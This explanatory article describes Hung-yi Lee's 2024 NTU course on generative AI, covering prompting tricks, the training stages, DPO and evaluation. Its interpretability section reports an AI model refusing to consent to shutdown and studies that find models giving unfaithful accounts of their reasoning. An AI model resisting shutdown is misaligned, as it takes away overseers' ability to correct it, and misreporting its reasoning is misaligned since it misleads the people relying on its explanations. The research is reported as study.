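# Hung-yi Lee's 2024 Course "Introduction to Generative AI"

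## Why Lee started the course and whom it was for

*Introduction to Generative AI* (生成式AI導論) was a one-semester course that Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) taught at National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei in the spring of 2024. Lee defined generative AI as machines that produce complex, structured objects such as text, images or speech. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. Students needed no background in AI, mathematics or programming, and Lee put the lectures on YouTube for people outside the class.

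Lee is a professor at National Taiwan University (NTU) who works on machine learning for speech and language. His 2021 teaching slides include a demonstration of synthesised Taiwanese speech and refer to his 2020 course on deep learning for human language. By 2024 he also had a following as a lecturer, with recordings of several editions of his Machine Learning course on YouTube, including one nicknamed the Pokémon edition. That course is for people who want to build models, and Lee started the new one because he suspected that many of them no longer needed to.

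### A question after class

Lee opened the course on 23 February 2024 with the slides *生成式人工智慧導論*, in which he traced it back to a conversation after a Machine Learning class in spring 2023. A student had asked how to make a machine sort articles into categories. Lee began with the textbook answer for a standard classification problem, which is to have people label a large number of articles by category and then train a model to reproduce the labels. Partway through, he asked why the student wanted to know. The student said their start-up needed it as a service, and Lee replied that in that case they should forget everything he had just said and use ChatGPT.

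Lee showed what he meant on one slide. He listed six categories (politics, society, finance, lifestyle, entertainment and sport), said that a news article would follow, and told the model to answer with only the category it belonged to. Then he left a space for the article. This text is a prompt, the instructions and information that a user gives a language model. Asking for only the category helps because a program that files articles can use the word "sport" much more easily than a paragraph explaining the choice. With a few lines of code to paste in each new article, the start-up would have its service without labelling data or training a model. Lee promised that the third assignment would teach students to call ChatGPT or Google's rival, Gemini, from their own programs.

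His advice seems slightly at odds with the rules of the class the student had just left. The homework rules on National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2023 Spring* (2023) page forbade students to use additional data or pre-trained models. That makes sense if the goal is to learn how to build a model, but a start-up has a different goal.

Lee captioned the next slide "My lord, the times have changed". He wrote that being able to develop a model yourself still matters, but you have to know when you need to and when you can use one that already exists. The slides contain no rule for deciding. Two likely considerations are that a small purpose-built classifier costs much less to run on millions of articles, and that a company may not want to send its documents to an outside firm. But to weigh them you need some idea of what training a model involves, which a person who has only used ChatGPT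 doesn't have. The anecdote rests on Lee's word, and he told it in a lecture a year later, so the dialogue probably isn't word for word.

### Aims and audience

Lee recommended ChatGPT warmly, but the course would not teach people how to use it. He raised the question on a slide and answered no. He said that ChatGPT is only one example of generative AI, that it is too easy to learn to fill a semester, and that anyone who wants help with it can find plenty elsewhere. Applications were also changing from day to day, so he would focus on concepts and principles.

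Lee compared generative AI to magic to explain why its principles matter even to people who only want to use the tools. The course would show how the trick is done, so that students could see the technology for what it is. Students would perform a few tricks with the teachers' guidance. This might not be enough to make them magicians, but he hoped it would be a start. There wasn't time to cover every technique in depth, so he referred students who wanted more to the research papers cited on his slides.

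The goal of the homework was "experience" (體驗). Students would build an application on top of generative AI and train a model of their own. Lee warned them that some of the experience would be bad, because training takes a long time and the results are hard to control. He compared these frustrations to a vaccine with mild side effects, which would prepare students for bigger trouble later, and joked that they were a feature, not a bug. Students who spend an evening watching a model ignore its training data learn something about such systems that is hard to convey in a lecture.

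Lee aimed the course at people who had already tried something like ChatGPT and wanted to understand the principles behind it and what else it made possible. He did not assume that they had taken an AI course, knew specialist mathematics or could program. He told them that this could be their first AI course, and that people who had already studied machine learning would also get something out of it.

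The enrolment rule was less open than the prerequisites. Lee admitted every applicant from two colleges, Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) and Liberal Arts, while applicants from other colleges entered a lottery, provisionally for 50 places. How the course counted towards a degree helps explain the choice of colleges. According to *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), it was an ordinary elective for EECS students and one of several ways for Liberal Arts students to meet a requirement. In total, 1,028 students enrolled, about four in five of them from EECS. Anyone who missed out could audit, and Lee played down the difference, noting that auditors got the slides and assignments and missed only the grades.

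According to NTU Highlights' *Unveiling Generative AI*, the university also wanted the course to be a starting point for students in many fields to bring knowledge of generative AI into their own professions. The article placed this aim in the context of 2023, when the Taiwanese press ran many stories about industries that AI would replace.

### The first lecture

Lee (2024), in *什麼是生成式人工智慧？* ("What is generative AI?"), began by separating generative AI from classification. A classifier chooses from a limited set of options, as a spam filter does, or a program that tells cats from dogs. Generative AI produces something whose parts have to fit together, such as the characters in an essay, the pixels in a picture or the sound samples in a recording. By this definition the start-up's problem was classification, yet Lee had sent the student to a generative tool, which shows how general such tools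 had become.

He then introduced machine learning as a way of finding a function automatically from data, with an example from middle school. Take the function y = ax + b, where a and b are unknown. When x is 4, y is 5; when x is 2, y is −1. So:

4a + b = 5
2a + b = −1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2a = 6, so a = 3 and b = 5 − 12 = −7. We can now find y for an x that was not in the data. When x is 1, y is 3 − 7 = −4.

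The numbers a and b are parameters, the values in a model that are set during training. The two known pairs are the training data, the search for a and b is training, and working out the answer for x = 1 is what Lee called testing, or inference. A program that tells cats from dogs is also a function, with a photograph as its input, the word "cat" or "dog" as its output, and tens of thousands of parameters instead of two. ChatGPT is a function too. On his slide, Lee put the figure at more than a hundred million parameters, which is low given that GPT-3, the model ChatGPT descends from, has 175 billion. When the function is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations in many layers, the method is called deep learning. Lee noted that most of today's generative AI relies on it.

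In the toy example, two equations determine two unknowns exactly, and a pupil can solve them on paper. Nobody can solve for billions of parameters that way, so the computer has to adjust them bit by bit until the outputs are close enough to the right ones. A model that fits its training data well may still fail on new input.

Lee used a counting example to show a problem particular to generation. Suppose someone asks for a 100-character Chinese essay, and Chinese has only 1,000 common characters. With 1,000 options for each position, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ possible texts. The universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one computer for every atom, each would have 10²²⁰ texts to search. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and most of the few good ones have never been written, so the machine can't simply look them up in its training data. Lee said the machine needs to be creative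 in this limited sense.

The solution is for the model to produce the answer one small piece at a time, as in word chain (文字接龍), a game Taiwanese children know. Lee's example was the question of which mountain is Taiwan's highest. Given the question, the model outputs 玉 ("jade"). Given the question followed by 玉, it outputs 山 ("mountain"). Given the question and both characters, it outputs a special marker that means the answer is complete, and the user reads 玉山, Yushan. A program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text is a language model.

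Each step is now a choice from a finite list, so it is a classification problem of the kind Lee had just set aside. For the 100-character essay, the model makes 100 choices among 1,000 options, so it computes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 scores. There are still as many possible essays as before, but the model never has to compare them with one another. A poor early choice stays in the text, however, and everything after it has to follow on from it. Lee pointed out that the same method works for pictures, pixel by pixel, and that OpenAI had once built an image model this way.

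He spoke of characters for simplicity, but actual language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and someone has to list the permitted tokens in advance. A later lecture, National Taiwan University's *今日的語言模型是如何做文字接龍的* ("How today's language models play word chain"), returned to this point and gave samples of the training data. One sample has the first four characters of a famous line by the Tang poet Li Bai as its input and the fifth as its correct output. An English equivalent would be "twinkle, twinkle, little" with "star" as the answer. Any existing text yields thousands of such pairs, so this part of the work doesn't need the labelling that Lee had begun to describe to the student in 2023.

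A model that can continue any text has no fixed job, so users need prompts to tell it what to do. National Taiwan University's slides of 1 March, *今日的生成式人工智慧厲害在哪裡* ("What is so impressive about today's generative AI"), contrast specialist tools with generalist ones. A translation program translates whatever it receives, but a language model has to be told to translate. Lee therefore taught his class to ask what they want ChatGPT to do, rather than what it can do for them. According to the slides, it can perhaps help if given the right instructions. When it doesn't, users can either improve their instructions and leave the model unchanged or train a model themselves, according to *2024 Hung-yi Lee*, the lecture notes of a YouTube viewer, shawn1251.

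### Timetable and assignments

The assignments follow those two routes in that order. Lee announced ten assignments worth ten points each, with some extra credit for online courses from the chip maker NVIDIA. Students could use AI to write their homework, and the teachers would use AI to grade it. The list below follows his February plan. On his difficulty scale, one means free marks, two means quick work for anyone not fussy about the score, and three means at least several hours of work.

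| Planned date | Assignment | Runs code | Trains a model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Feb | A world where real and fake are hard to tell apart | | | 1 |
| 1 Mar | An essay contest in which every entrant is an AI | | | 1 |
| 8 Mar | Build your own application with AI | yes | | 2 |
| 22 Mar | Become a master hypnotist of AI | perhaps | | 2 |
| 29 Mar | Train your own language model | yes | yes | 3 |
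| 12 Apr | AI learns from human feedback | yes | yes | 2 |
| 3 May | Find out what generative AI is thinking | yes | | 2 |
| 10 May | Safety issues of generative AI | yes | | 2 |
| 17 May | Quick summaries of lecture videos | yes | | 2 |
| 31 May | Customise your own image generator | yes | yes | 3 |

Although students were not expected to program, the course involved a lot of code, and the hardest training exercise used a model with 7 billion parameters. Lee said everything would run on Colab or Kaggle, two free services that execute code in a web browser, so students had nothing to install. He compared the total workload to that of a substantial general-education course or a light elective. Students normally had two weeks per assignment, and at least the third assignment followed the calendar, as the teaching assistants 尤, 陳 and 呂 (2024) set its deadline in *GenAI HW3* for 23:59 on 21 March.

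Classes met on Friday afternoons for two hours, with a third hour in reserve for questions. The February plan spread the topics over 15 weeks, including two holidays and guest talks by teams from the chip maker MediaTek, NVIDIA and TAIDE, a Taiwanese language-model project. The lectures did not keep to this plan. Prompting and AI agents (language models that plan and act over many steps) were to share 1 March, but Lee's slides on agents, *以大型語言模型打造的 AI Agent*, are dated 12 April. The Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, moved from 22 March to 3 May, where it joined the lecture on interpretability, the study of why a model gives the output it does. The interpretability slides, National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢？*, carry the planned date. Evaluation and ethics moved from 12 April to 10 May, and the evaluation slides from National Taiwan University (2024) include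 a leaderboard of models from that day.

The viewer's notes list the recordings in the order they finally appeared on YouTube, starting with the introduction and moving through prompting, training, agents, the Transformer, interpretability, evaluation and safety, and then strategies for generating text and images. shawn1251 lists three recordings each for prompting and training, so both topics seem to have grown well beyond what was planned. Speech, planned for two weeks in May, does not appear among lectures 0 to 18, though National Taiwan University hosts a separate set of slides on speech models. If the training assignments went out as planned on 29 March and 12 April, students were training language models some weeks before Lee taught them the inner workings of the Transformer.

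## From writing prompts to training a model

The move from prompting to training follows from Lee's contrast between specialists (專才), such as a translation program, and generalists (通才), such as ChatGPT, which need an instruction before they do anything useful. Lee wrote, as a pun, that AI had evolved from a tool (工具) into a 工具人, or "tool person", Taiwanese slang for someone who runs errands for whoever asks. He argued that asking what ChatGPT can do assumes a fixed set of functions, while asking what you want it to do makes you describe the job.

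If a prompt doesn't get the result you want, you can improve it or train the model. Lee explained both options by treating the model as a function, f. Improving the prompt changes only the input to f, an approach he called "I can't change the model, so I'll change myself". Training changes the model's parameters, which turns f into a new function, f′. This requires access to the parameters, and Lee's example was LLaMA, whose parameters Meta had released.

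### Changing the prompt

Lee began the prompting lectures on 1 March by telling the class that the lectures would not involve training a model. He suggested thinking of a language model as a new assistant who works online and has ordinary knowledge and understanding, but knows nothing particular to the user. A prompt needs no special format, but it has to include whatever the assistant would otherwise have to guess.

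Sometimes a description is not enough and an example works better. Lee gave a nice case in an interview outside the course, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *只要掌握指令,就能掌舵AI*. Suppose you want a travel diary in 晶晶體, a way of writing Chinese with English words dropped in. A first prompt might be:

> Write a travel diary in 晶晶體, a style that mixes English into Chinese.

Lee said that ChatGPT might not understand this, even with the definition. The improved prompt adds two samples:

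> Write a travel diary in 晶晶體, a style that mixes English into Chinese. For example: 我要去 meeting ("I have to go to a meeting"); 這件事情要 check ("this needs checking").

Lee said ChatGPT gradually gets the idea when given the samples. The wording of the two prompts is reconstructed, but the definition and the samples are his.

A model may not use the examples in its prompt. Lee showed a prompt with short sentences labelled positive or negative, followed by "I feel very happy" for the model to label. A model that already knows what "positive" means could ignore the examples and still get this right. Researchers therefore gave the examples wrong labels, so that a model that relied on them would answer incorrectly. Lee reported that in 2022 the models still answered correctly, which suggested that they had not learned from the examples. In 2023, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*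 found that the strongest models did start to follow the wrong labels.

Lee's most striking example of adding information to a prompt was Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate it when the prompt included a textbook of the language. Lee asked the class whether the model could still do so if the next prompt left out the textbook. It could not, because the textbook was only part of the input and did not change the model's parameters. People who correct a chatbot and expect the correction to carry over to a new conversation are mistaken for the same reason.

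Lee also taught what he called magic spells (神奇咒語), stock phrases that improve answers for no obvious reason. One was "Let's think step by step". Another, in the notes of shawn1251, was "This is very important to my career". Lee's group had even used a second program to search for a phrase that made GPT-3 give long answers, and it came up with the word "ways" repeated over and over. He warned that the spells do not work on every model or every task, and he had figures to show how quickly they wear off:

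| GPT-3.5 version | No spell | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 72% | 88% |
| February 2024 | 85% | 89% |

In eight months the gain fell from 16 percentage points to 4. Lee explained that by 2024 GPT-3.5 wrote out its working on maths problems without being asked. He said a model should always make its full effort, not only when someone tells it to think.

Writing out the working helps because the word chain then includes the equation when the model predicts the result. A model that answers at once has to predict the result from the question alone. Lee treated this as one case of a broader technique, splitting a task into steps. For a long report, for example, a user can ask for an outline first and then for each part separately.

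You can also ask the model to check its answer, since checking is often easier than solving. National Taiwan University's slides of 8 March use an old puzzle about a cage of chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 feet. You can reject an answer of 20 chickens and 20 rabbits without solving the puzzle, because that makes 40 heads. Whether this works depends on the model. According to a student's notes, *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第4講*, Lee asked for an introduction to the university's rose festival, which does not exist, and got an invented description. GPT-4 found the error when he told it to check, but GPT-3.5 did not.

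Another trick is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. The answers can differ because a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If three attempts at a maths problem give 3, 5 and 3, you take 3.

Lee then covered tools, which can handle jobs that language models do badly, such as multiplying large numbers. His example was the question of how many Taiwan dollars you get for five US dollars. The model outputs a special marker followed by a search request for the exchange rate. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result, 31.5, to the text. The model then outputs a request for a calculator to multiply 5 by 31.5, gets back 157.5, and finishes its sentence. The model is still doing word chain throughout, but some of the tokens it predicts trigger other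 programs. It also determines when to call a tool, and it can get this wrong. According to the student's notes, GPT-4 seemed to make a picture whenever the character for "draw" appeared.

The last technique was to have several models work together. In the simplest version, one model sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. In others, two models argue while a third decides when they have agreed, or each model gets a role, such as project manager, programmer or user. Lee also described a system in which models score one another's contributions and those with low scores are removed. He noted that academic papers had mostly tested such teams on fairly simple tasks, so it wasn't clear how much they would help with real work.

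In Assignment 3, students put the first route into practice by building an application around a commercial model. One option was a summariser. According to Chiang and colleagues, students had to write a prompt that made the model summarise any document a user submitted, and send that prompt through an API, which lets one program use another. Lee had recommended this arrangement to the student with the start-up. Assignment 4, "Become a master hypnotist of AI", was next in the plan and, judging by its title, was probably another prompting exercise.

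### The three stages of training

In the National Taiwan University slides of 12 April, Lee gives the three stages of training names that sound like they come from a martial-arts novel. He calls pre-training "self-study, to build up strength" (自我學習，累積實力), instruction fine-tuning "a master's guidance, to bring out potential" (名師指點，發揮潛力), and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "real combat, to polish technique" (參與實戰，打磨技巧).

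In pre-training, the model plays word chain on an enormous amount of ordinary text. shawn1251's notes divide what the model must learn into knowledge of language and knowledge of the world. Grammar is easier to learn than facts, which can depend on conditions. For example, water boils at 100°C, but at a lower temperature on a mountain. People do little in this stage beyond cleaning the data, such as by removing harmful pages and duplicates.

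The resulting model has learned a lot but is nearly useless as an assistant. In an example from National Taiwan University's 2025 slides, someone asked a LLaMA 2 model at this stage what machine learning is. It gave a reasonable two-sentence definition, then repeated it and kept going, because its training had not taught it to answer a question once and stop.

In the second stage, people write questions with good answers, such as "Who are you?" and "I am an AI", and the model learns to continue each question with its answer. People's time is expensive, so there are few examples, and a model can fit a few examples with a silly rule. National Taiwan University's slides of 22 March give the example of a model that has only seen the question about Taiwan's highest mountain. The rule "if the question contains 最 ('most'), answer Yushan" fits this data, but a model that learned it would also answer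 Yushan when asked for the deepest ocean trench in the world.

Lee's remedy was to start with the parameters from pre-training and change them only a little. A pre-trained model already continues "the highest mountain in Taiwan is" with Yushan and "the highest mountain in the world is" with Everest. Its parameters need only a small change for it to answer questions sensibly, but would need a large one for it to follow the silly rule. Lee supported this with an experiment by 劉記良 and 許宗嫄. They took a model pre-trained on text in 104 languages, fine-tuned it on reading-comprehension questions in English only, and tested it in Chinese. It scored 78.8 out of 100, while an older type of model, trained on the Chinese questions without pre-training, scored 78.1. Fine-tuning on the Chinese questions raised the score to 88.7, and people scored 93.3.

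One way to keep the change small is LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a few new ones alongside them. A table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, a typical size inside a 7-billion-parameter model, holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to the whole table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

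A model fine-tuned only on translations becomes a specialist in translation, while one fine-tuned on examples of many tasks becomes a generalist that follows instructions. Fine-tuning can take surprisingly little computing. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, it took 0.2% of the computing used for pre-training. Some developers saved money on human writers by having ChatGPT generate both the questions and the answers, though Lee pointed students to OpenAI's terms of use as a possible risk. Outsiders could not afford pre-training, so Lee said the era in which anyone can fine-tune a large model began with Meta's release of LLaMA, a pre-trained model.

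In the third stage, people compare answers the model has produced instead of writing their own, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. Comparing is easier than writing, since you can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. The model also learns from the answer as a whole in this stage, whereas in the second stage it learns one token at a time, on the assumption that a series of good choices makes a good answer.

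Lee compared this with AlphaGo, the Go program that learned first from records of human games and then by playing. The rules of Go determine who wins, but people have to judge whether a language model's answer is good, and they only have time to judge so many. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements and score answers in their place. Lee called it a "virtual human" and warned that learning too much from it does harm, because people may not like the answers it scores highly. He also left the class with the harder problem of what to do when people themselves can't tell which answer is right.

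### Tang poems and manga

Assignments 5 and 6 correspond to the second and third stages. Students did no pre-training, so "training your own language model" meant adjusting a model that someone else had pre-trained.

In Assignment 5, students taught a model to continue a Tang poem from its first two lines. According to an online summary of the handout, *《生成式 AI》课程 作业6 大语言模型(LLM)的训练微调 Fine Tuning -- part1*, the sample code used the 7-billion-parameter model from the TAIDE project. The teaching team asked students not to share the model outside the course before its release in mid-April. The sample code trained on 1,040 of the 5,000 poems in the data set, and students chose how many to use.

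They then produced 15 poems, adjusting the settings that control how the model randomly picks each character. The main one is temperature. If the model gives one character a probability of 50% and another 25%, the first is twice as likely at a temperature of 1, four times as likely at 0.5, and about 1.4 times as likely at 2. Low temperatures produce safe, repetitive poems, while high ones add variety and mistakes. No setting is correct, so the exercise is useful for people who expect computer settings to have a right answer.

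In Assignment 6, Chiang and colleagues had students train a model to favour live-action adaptations of manga (Japanese comics). The students varied the number of training examples and the number of passes through them, and reported how the model's answers changed. The topic is harmless, and the exercise shows that the method will push a model towards whatever the chosen answers favour, sensible or not.

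The exercise used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and learns straight from pairs of answers. Lee's slides name the method without giving its formula. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and in slightly simplified notation the quantity that training tries to make small is:

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ) ]

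Here x is a prompt, y₁ is the answer people preferred and y₂ is the one they rejected. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, log is the natural logarithm, and E means the average over all the pairs in the training data. β is a positive number that the person training the model chooses. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the frozen copy.

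The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the course. The prompt is a question about whether manga should become live-action films. The original model gives the enthusiastic answer a probability of 0.1 and the dismissive one 0.4. (Full sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, both answers have a probability of 0.2. The fractions are now 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.693 and −0.693. With β = 0.5, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.693, σ of this is 0.667, and the loss has fallen to 0.405. A student who stopped training here would have a model that does not yet favour the enthusiastic answer.

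Lee had beginners train a model with 7 billion parameters, though a smaller one would have trained faster. He admitted that training a model of this size was no big deal in 2024, then invited students to imagine going back to 2019, when he had lectured on GPT-2. That OpenAI model had caused a sensation with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as the students' models had. He compared GPT-2 to a demon in the anime *Frieren*, and his students to the human mages. The demon wakes after 80 years to find that every mage now learns its once unstoppable killing spell. Training a model larger than GPT-2 gives beginners a feel for the speed of the field that a chart wouldn't.

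### What has dated

The magic spells have become the most outdated part of Lee's advice, as his own figures suggested they would. By autumn 2025, his lecture on using existing models was titled "Context Engineering & AI Agent" (National Taiwan University, 2025). Context engineering means managing everything in the model's input, and it covers most of what he taught in 2024 about added information and tools. His general advice has also lasted, and National Taiwan University Library (2025) was still quoting "ask what you want ChatGPT to do" in its training course.

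Lee also kept the three stages. National Taiwan University's slides for autumn 2025 present them as preschool, school and going out into society, with each stage starting from the parameters of the one before. The contrast with Go is weaker in maths and programming, though, because a rule can settle whether an answer is right without anyone being asked for a preference. For his 2025 class, *Machine Learning HW7 RLHF* (鄭, 袁 and 陳, 2025) listed the DPO paper alongside the one on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers rewarded it for answers in those subjects that a computer could check.

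A model that learns a new skill through fine-tuning can lose old ones. Another exercise from that spring, "Fine-tuning Leads to Forgetting" in *Homework 6* by 馮, 劉 and 吳 (2025), covers this problem. Anyone repeating the Tang-poem exercise today would benefit from checking what else the model can still do afterwards.

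## How the course taught interpretability, evaluation and safety

Students who had trained a model could see its answers change, but not why it gave any particular answer. Lee addressed that problem in his lecture on 3 May. According to a student's notes, *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講*, he began by telling some language models that he was going to shut them down, and he showed the class their replies. The student thought the reply from Claude, Anthropic's model, was a bit too human.

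Lee opened his slides with another episode of *Frieren*. In it, a demon child calls for its mother when humans are about to kill it, because it has learned that the word makes them hesitate. This is fairly clearly comparable to a chatbot that asks to stay switched on, since the words affect people whether or not there is any feeling behind them.

### Tracing a reply to its training texts

Lee then showed research on where such replies come from. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined a conversation in which a user asked an early Anthropic assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers searched the training data for the texts that most increased the likelihood of this reply.

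The direct way to measure a text's effect is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of texts. Influence functions estimate the effect instead:

influence of text z on reply f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) measures how badly the model predicts the text z, and f measures how likely the model is to give the reply. ∇ stands for a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Training on z moves the parameters in the direction −∇L(z). H describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists changes to each parameter, so multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement where that resistance is strong. Multiplying by ∇f converts the result into a change in the reply's likelihood.

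A made-up model with one parameter, θ, shows the arithmetic. Training on the examples 2, 4 and 6 sets θ to their average, 4. To estimate the effect of adding the example 10, we use the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is an example. The gradient for the new example is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the push is +6. The new example has a weight of one third, like the others, so the method predicts that θ will become 4 + 6/3 = 6. This is higher than the true average of the four numbers, 5.5, because the method extrapolates in a straight line from the current parameters. The error shrinks when each example is a tiny part of the data.

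Grosse and colleagues applied an approximate version to models of several sizes. In the largest, with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the ship's computer, Hal, learns that the crew is leaving. Another influential text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the reply. One was about Anglican bishops in America, and another about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

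Lee also used the study to show that larger models apply what they learn in one language to others. According to the student's notes, the researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish. The texts that influenced the English version also influenced the translations in the largest model, but not in the smallest.

The notes' summary, that the model didn't want to be shut down because it had read science fiction, is stronger than the evidence allows. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data, and they found that influence was spread over many texts. They also ran the calculation on the pre-trained model, although the assistant that refused had been fine-tuned. The stories are a plausible source of what the assistant said, but we can't tell from the study how much fine-tuning contributed.

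### Looking inside

People who call AI a "black box" may mean that its developers keep it secret, or that nobody can follow its calculations as they could those of a small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions). Lee concentrated on the more modest aim of explaining a particular output to a particular listener. He said there was no standard for a good explanation because it depends on the audience. In his example, a model continues 李宏毅幾班 ("which class is Hung-yi Lee in?") with the name of the air-conditioner maker Daikin, and the explanation is that Daikin has an advertisement. A listener has to know the advertisement to get the joke.

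The simplest method Lee taught for finding which part of an input led to an output is to hide part of the input and run the model again. Suppose a model translates 天氣真好 as "The weather is really nice". If "nice" disappears when you hide 好 ("good"), 好 was responsible. Hiding 請 ("please") in the instruction should make no difference. A quicker version uses gradients to calculate how much a small change to each part of the input would affect the output.

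Attention weights also suggest which input tokens influenced the output. When a Transformer processes a token, it mixes in information from earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. If the weights are highest for 翻譯 ("translate") and 好 when the model outputs "nice", those characters probably mattered most. A high weight shows only that the model drew on a character, so hiding the character is a stronger test of whether the output depended on it.

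Lee illustrated what attention can reveal with *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), a study of prompts that contain sentences labelled positive or negative. In the model's early layers, each label gathered information from its sentence. In the later layers, the model used the labels to choose its answer. This suggests that keeping the labels and dropping the sentences could save computation. The finding also helps predict mistakes, since a model is likely to confuse two labels whose internal representations are nearly the same.

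Probing examines those representations directly. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. To find out whether a layer holds information about grammar, you train a small classifier to tell nouns from verbs using only that layer's numbers, then test it on new sentences. Lee asked the class what could go wrong. According to the student's notes, the classifier may fail because it was poorly trained, even though the information is there. A powerful classifier can also succeed by learning the grammar itself, even when the layer doesn't hold that information.

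Researchers have found more than grammar this way. One team recovered a rough world map from LLaMA's representations of place names. Lee's student 徐有齊 repeated this with Taiwanese neighbourhoods and got more accurate locations from TAIDE, which was trained on more traditional Chinese, than from LLaMA. Lee also described a "lie detector" that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained on a model's representations of true and false statements, such as "the Earth goes round the Sun" and "ice sinks in water". It classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model, which is well above chance but too low to rely on for any single statement.

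### Asking the model

A language model can also answer questions about itself. You can ask why it put an article in a certain category, have it explain the choice as if to a child, or ask how confident it is. Lee gave the example of asking whether "I is good" contains a grammatical error. You can read the probability the model assigns to "yes" or ask it for a confidence score, and the two numbers may differ.

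The student's notes say these stated scores are accurate, but the two papers on Lee's slide report mixed results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated scores were often more reliable than the model's probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models tended to be overconfident.

Lee ended by warning that a model's statements about itself may not be credible. The notes link this to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

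Newer models have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

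Models' self-reports are sometimes accurate, however. Later that year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted concepts into models' internal representations and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. He reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. A user who sees only a model's explanation still can't tell an accurate one from a plausible invention.

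Assignment 7 let students try both approaches. According to one student's write-up, *【李宏毅-生成式AI】Spring 2024, HW7*, students first used gradients and attention weights to find which input tokens mattered in a translation and a sentence completion. When the model produced "Washington", the most important token was "George". Students then asked ChatGPT to classify a glowing film review, explain its answer and score each word's importance from −1 to 1. It gave high scores to words like "compelling" and "powerful". The student judged this reasonable, and it is, but someone who had never looked inside ChatGPT could have produced the same list, so deleting "compelling" and asking again would have been a better check.

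### Measuring how good a model is

Lee showed that evaluating a model is difficult even with multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers are known. If the correct option is B, a model might write "the answer is b", or give the value instead of the letter, and a simple marking program would reject both. Comparing only the probabilities of A, B, C and D avoids this problem, but it might give credit to a model that would have written something else. Some models are also biased towards certain letters, so moving all the correct answers to A can change their scores.

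Translations and summaries are even harder to evaluate because they have many good answers. The traditional scores, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words shared with a reference answer. In Lee's example, the reference uses 幽默 ("humor") and the model writes 詼諧, which means much the same but shares no characters with it. Lee asked whether that should count as completely wrong.

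A made-up English example shows how a bad answer can score higher than a good one. If the reference is "The film was very funny", the output "The movie was hilarious" shares two of its four words with the reference, or 50%, while "The film was very long" shares four of its five, or 80%. Full BLEU also compares sequences of words, which widens the gap here because the good answer has no two-word sequence in common with the reference.

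People can recognise that "hilarious" means "very funny", so Lee turned to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, in much the same way as chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points therefore wins about 64% of the votes between them, so it can rank well above the other and still lose more than a third of the time.

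Voters have biases too. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the arena's organisers found that length and formatting affected the votes. When they adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Voters may also prefer a confident answer without checking whether it is true.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a strong model do the judging. In 2023, as Chiang and colleagues note, Lee and Cheng-Han Chiang showed that a model given clear criteria could produce ratings close to those of human experts. But model judges tend to favour longer answers, according to shawn1251's lecture notes, and students noticed this in the GPT-4 grader that marked their homework. One remedy on Lee's slides is a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that estimates which answer would have won if both had been the same length.

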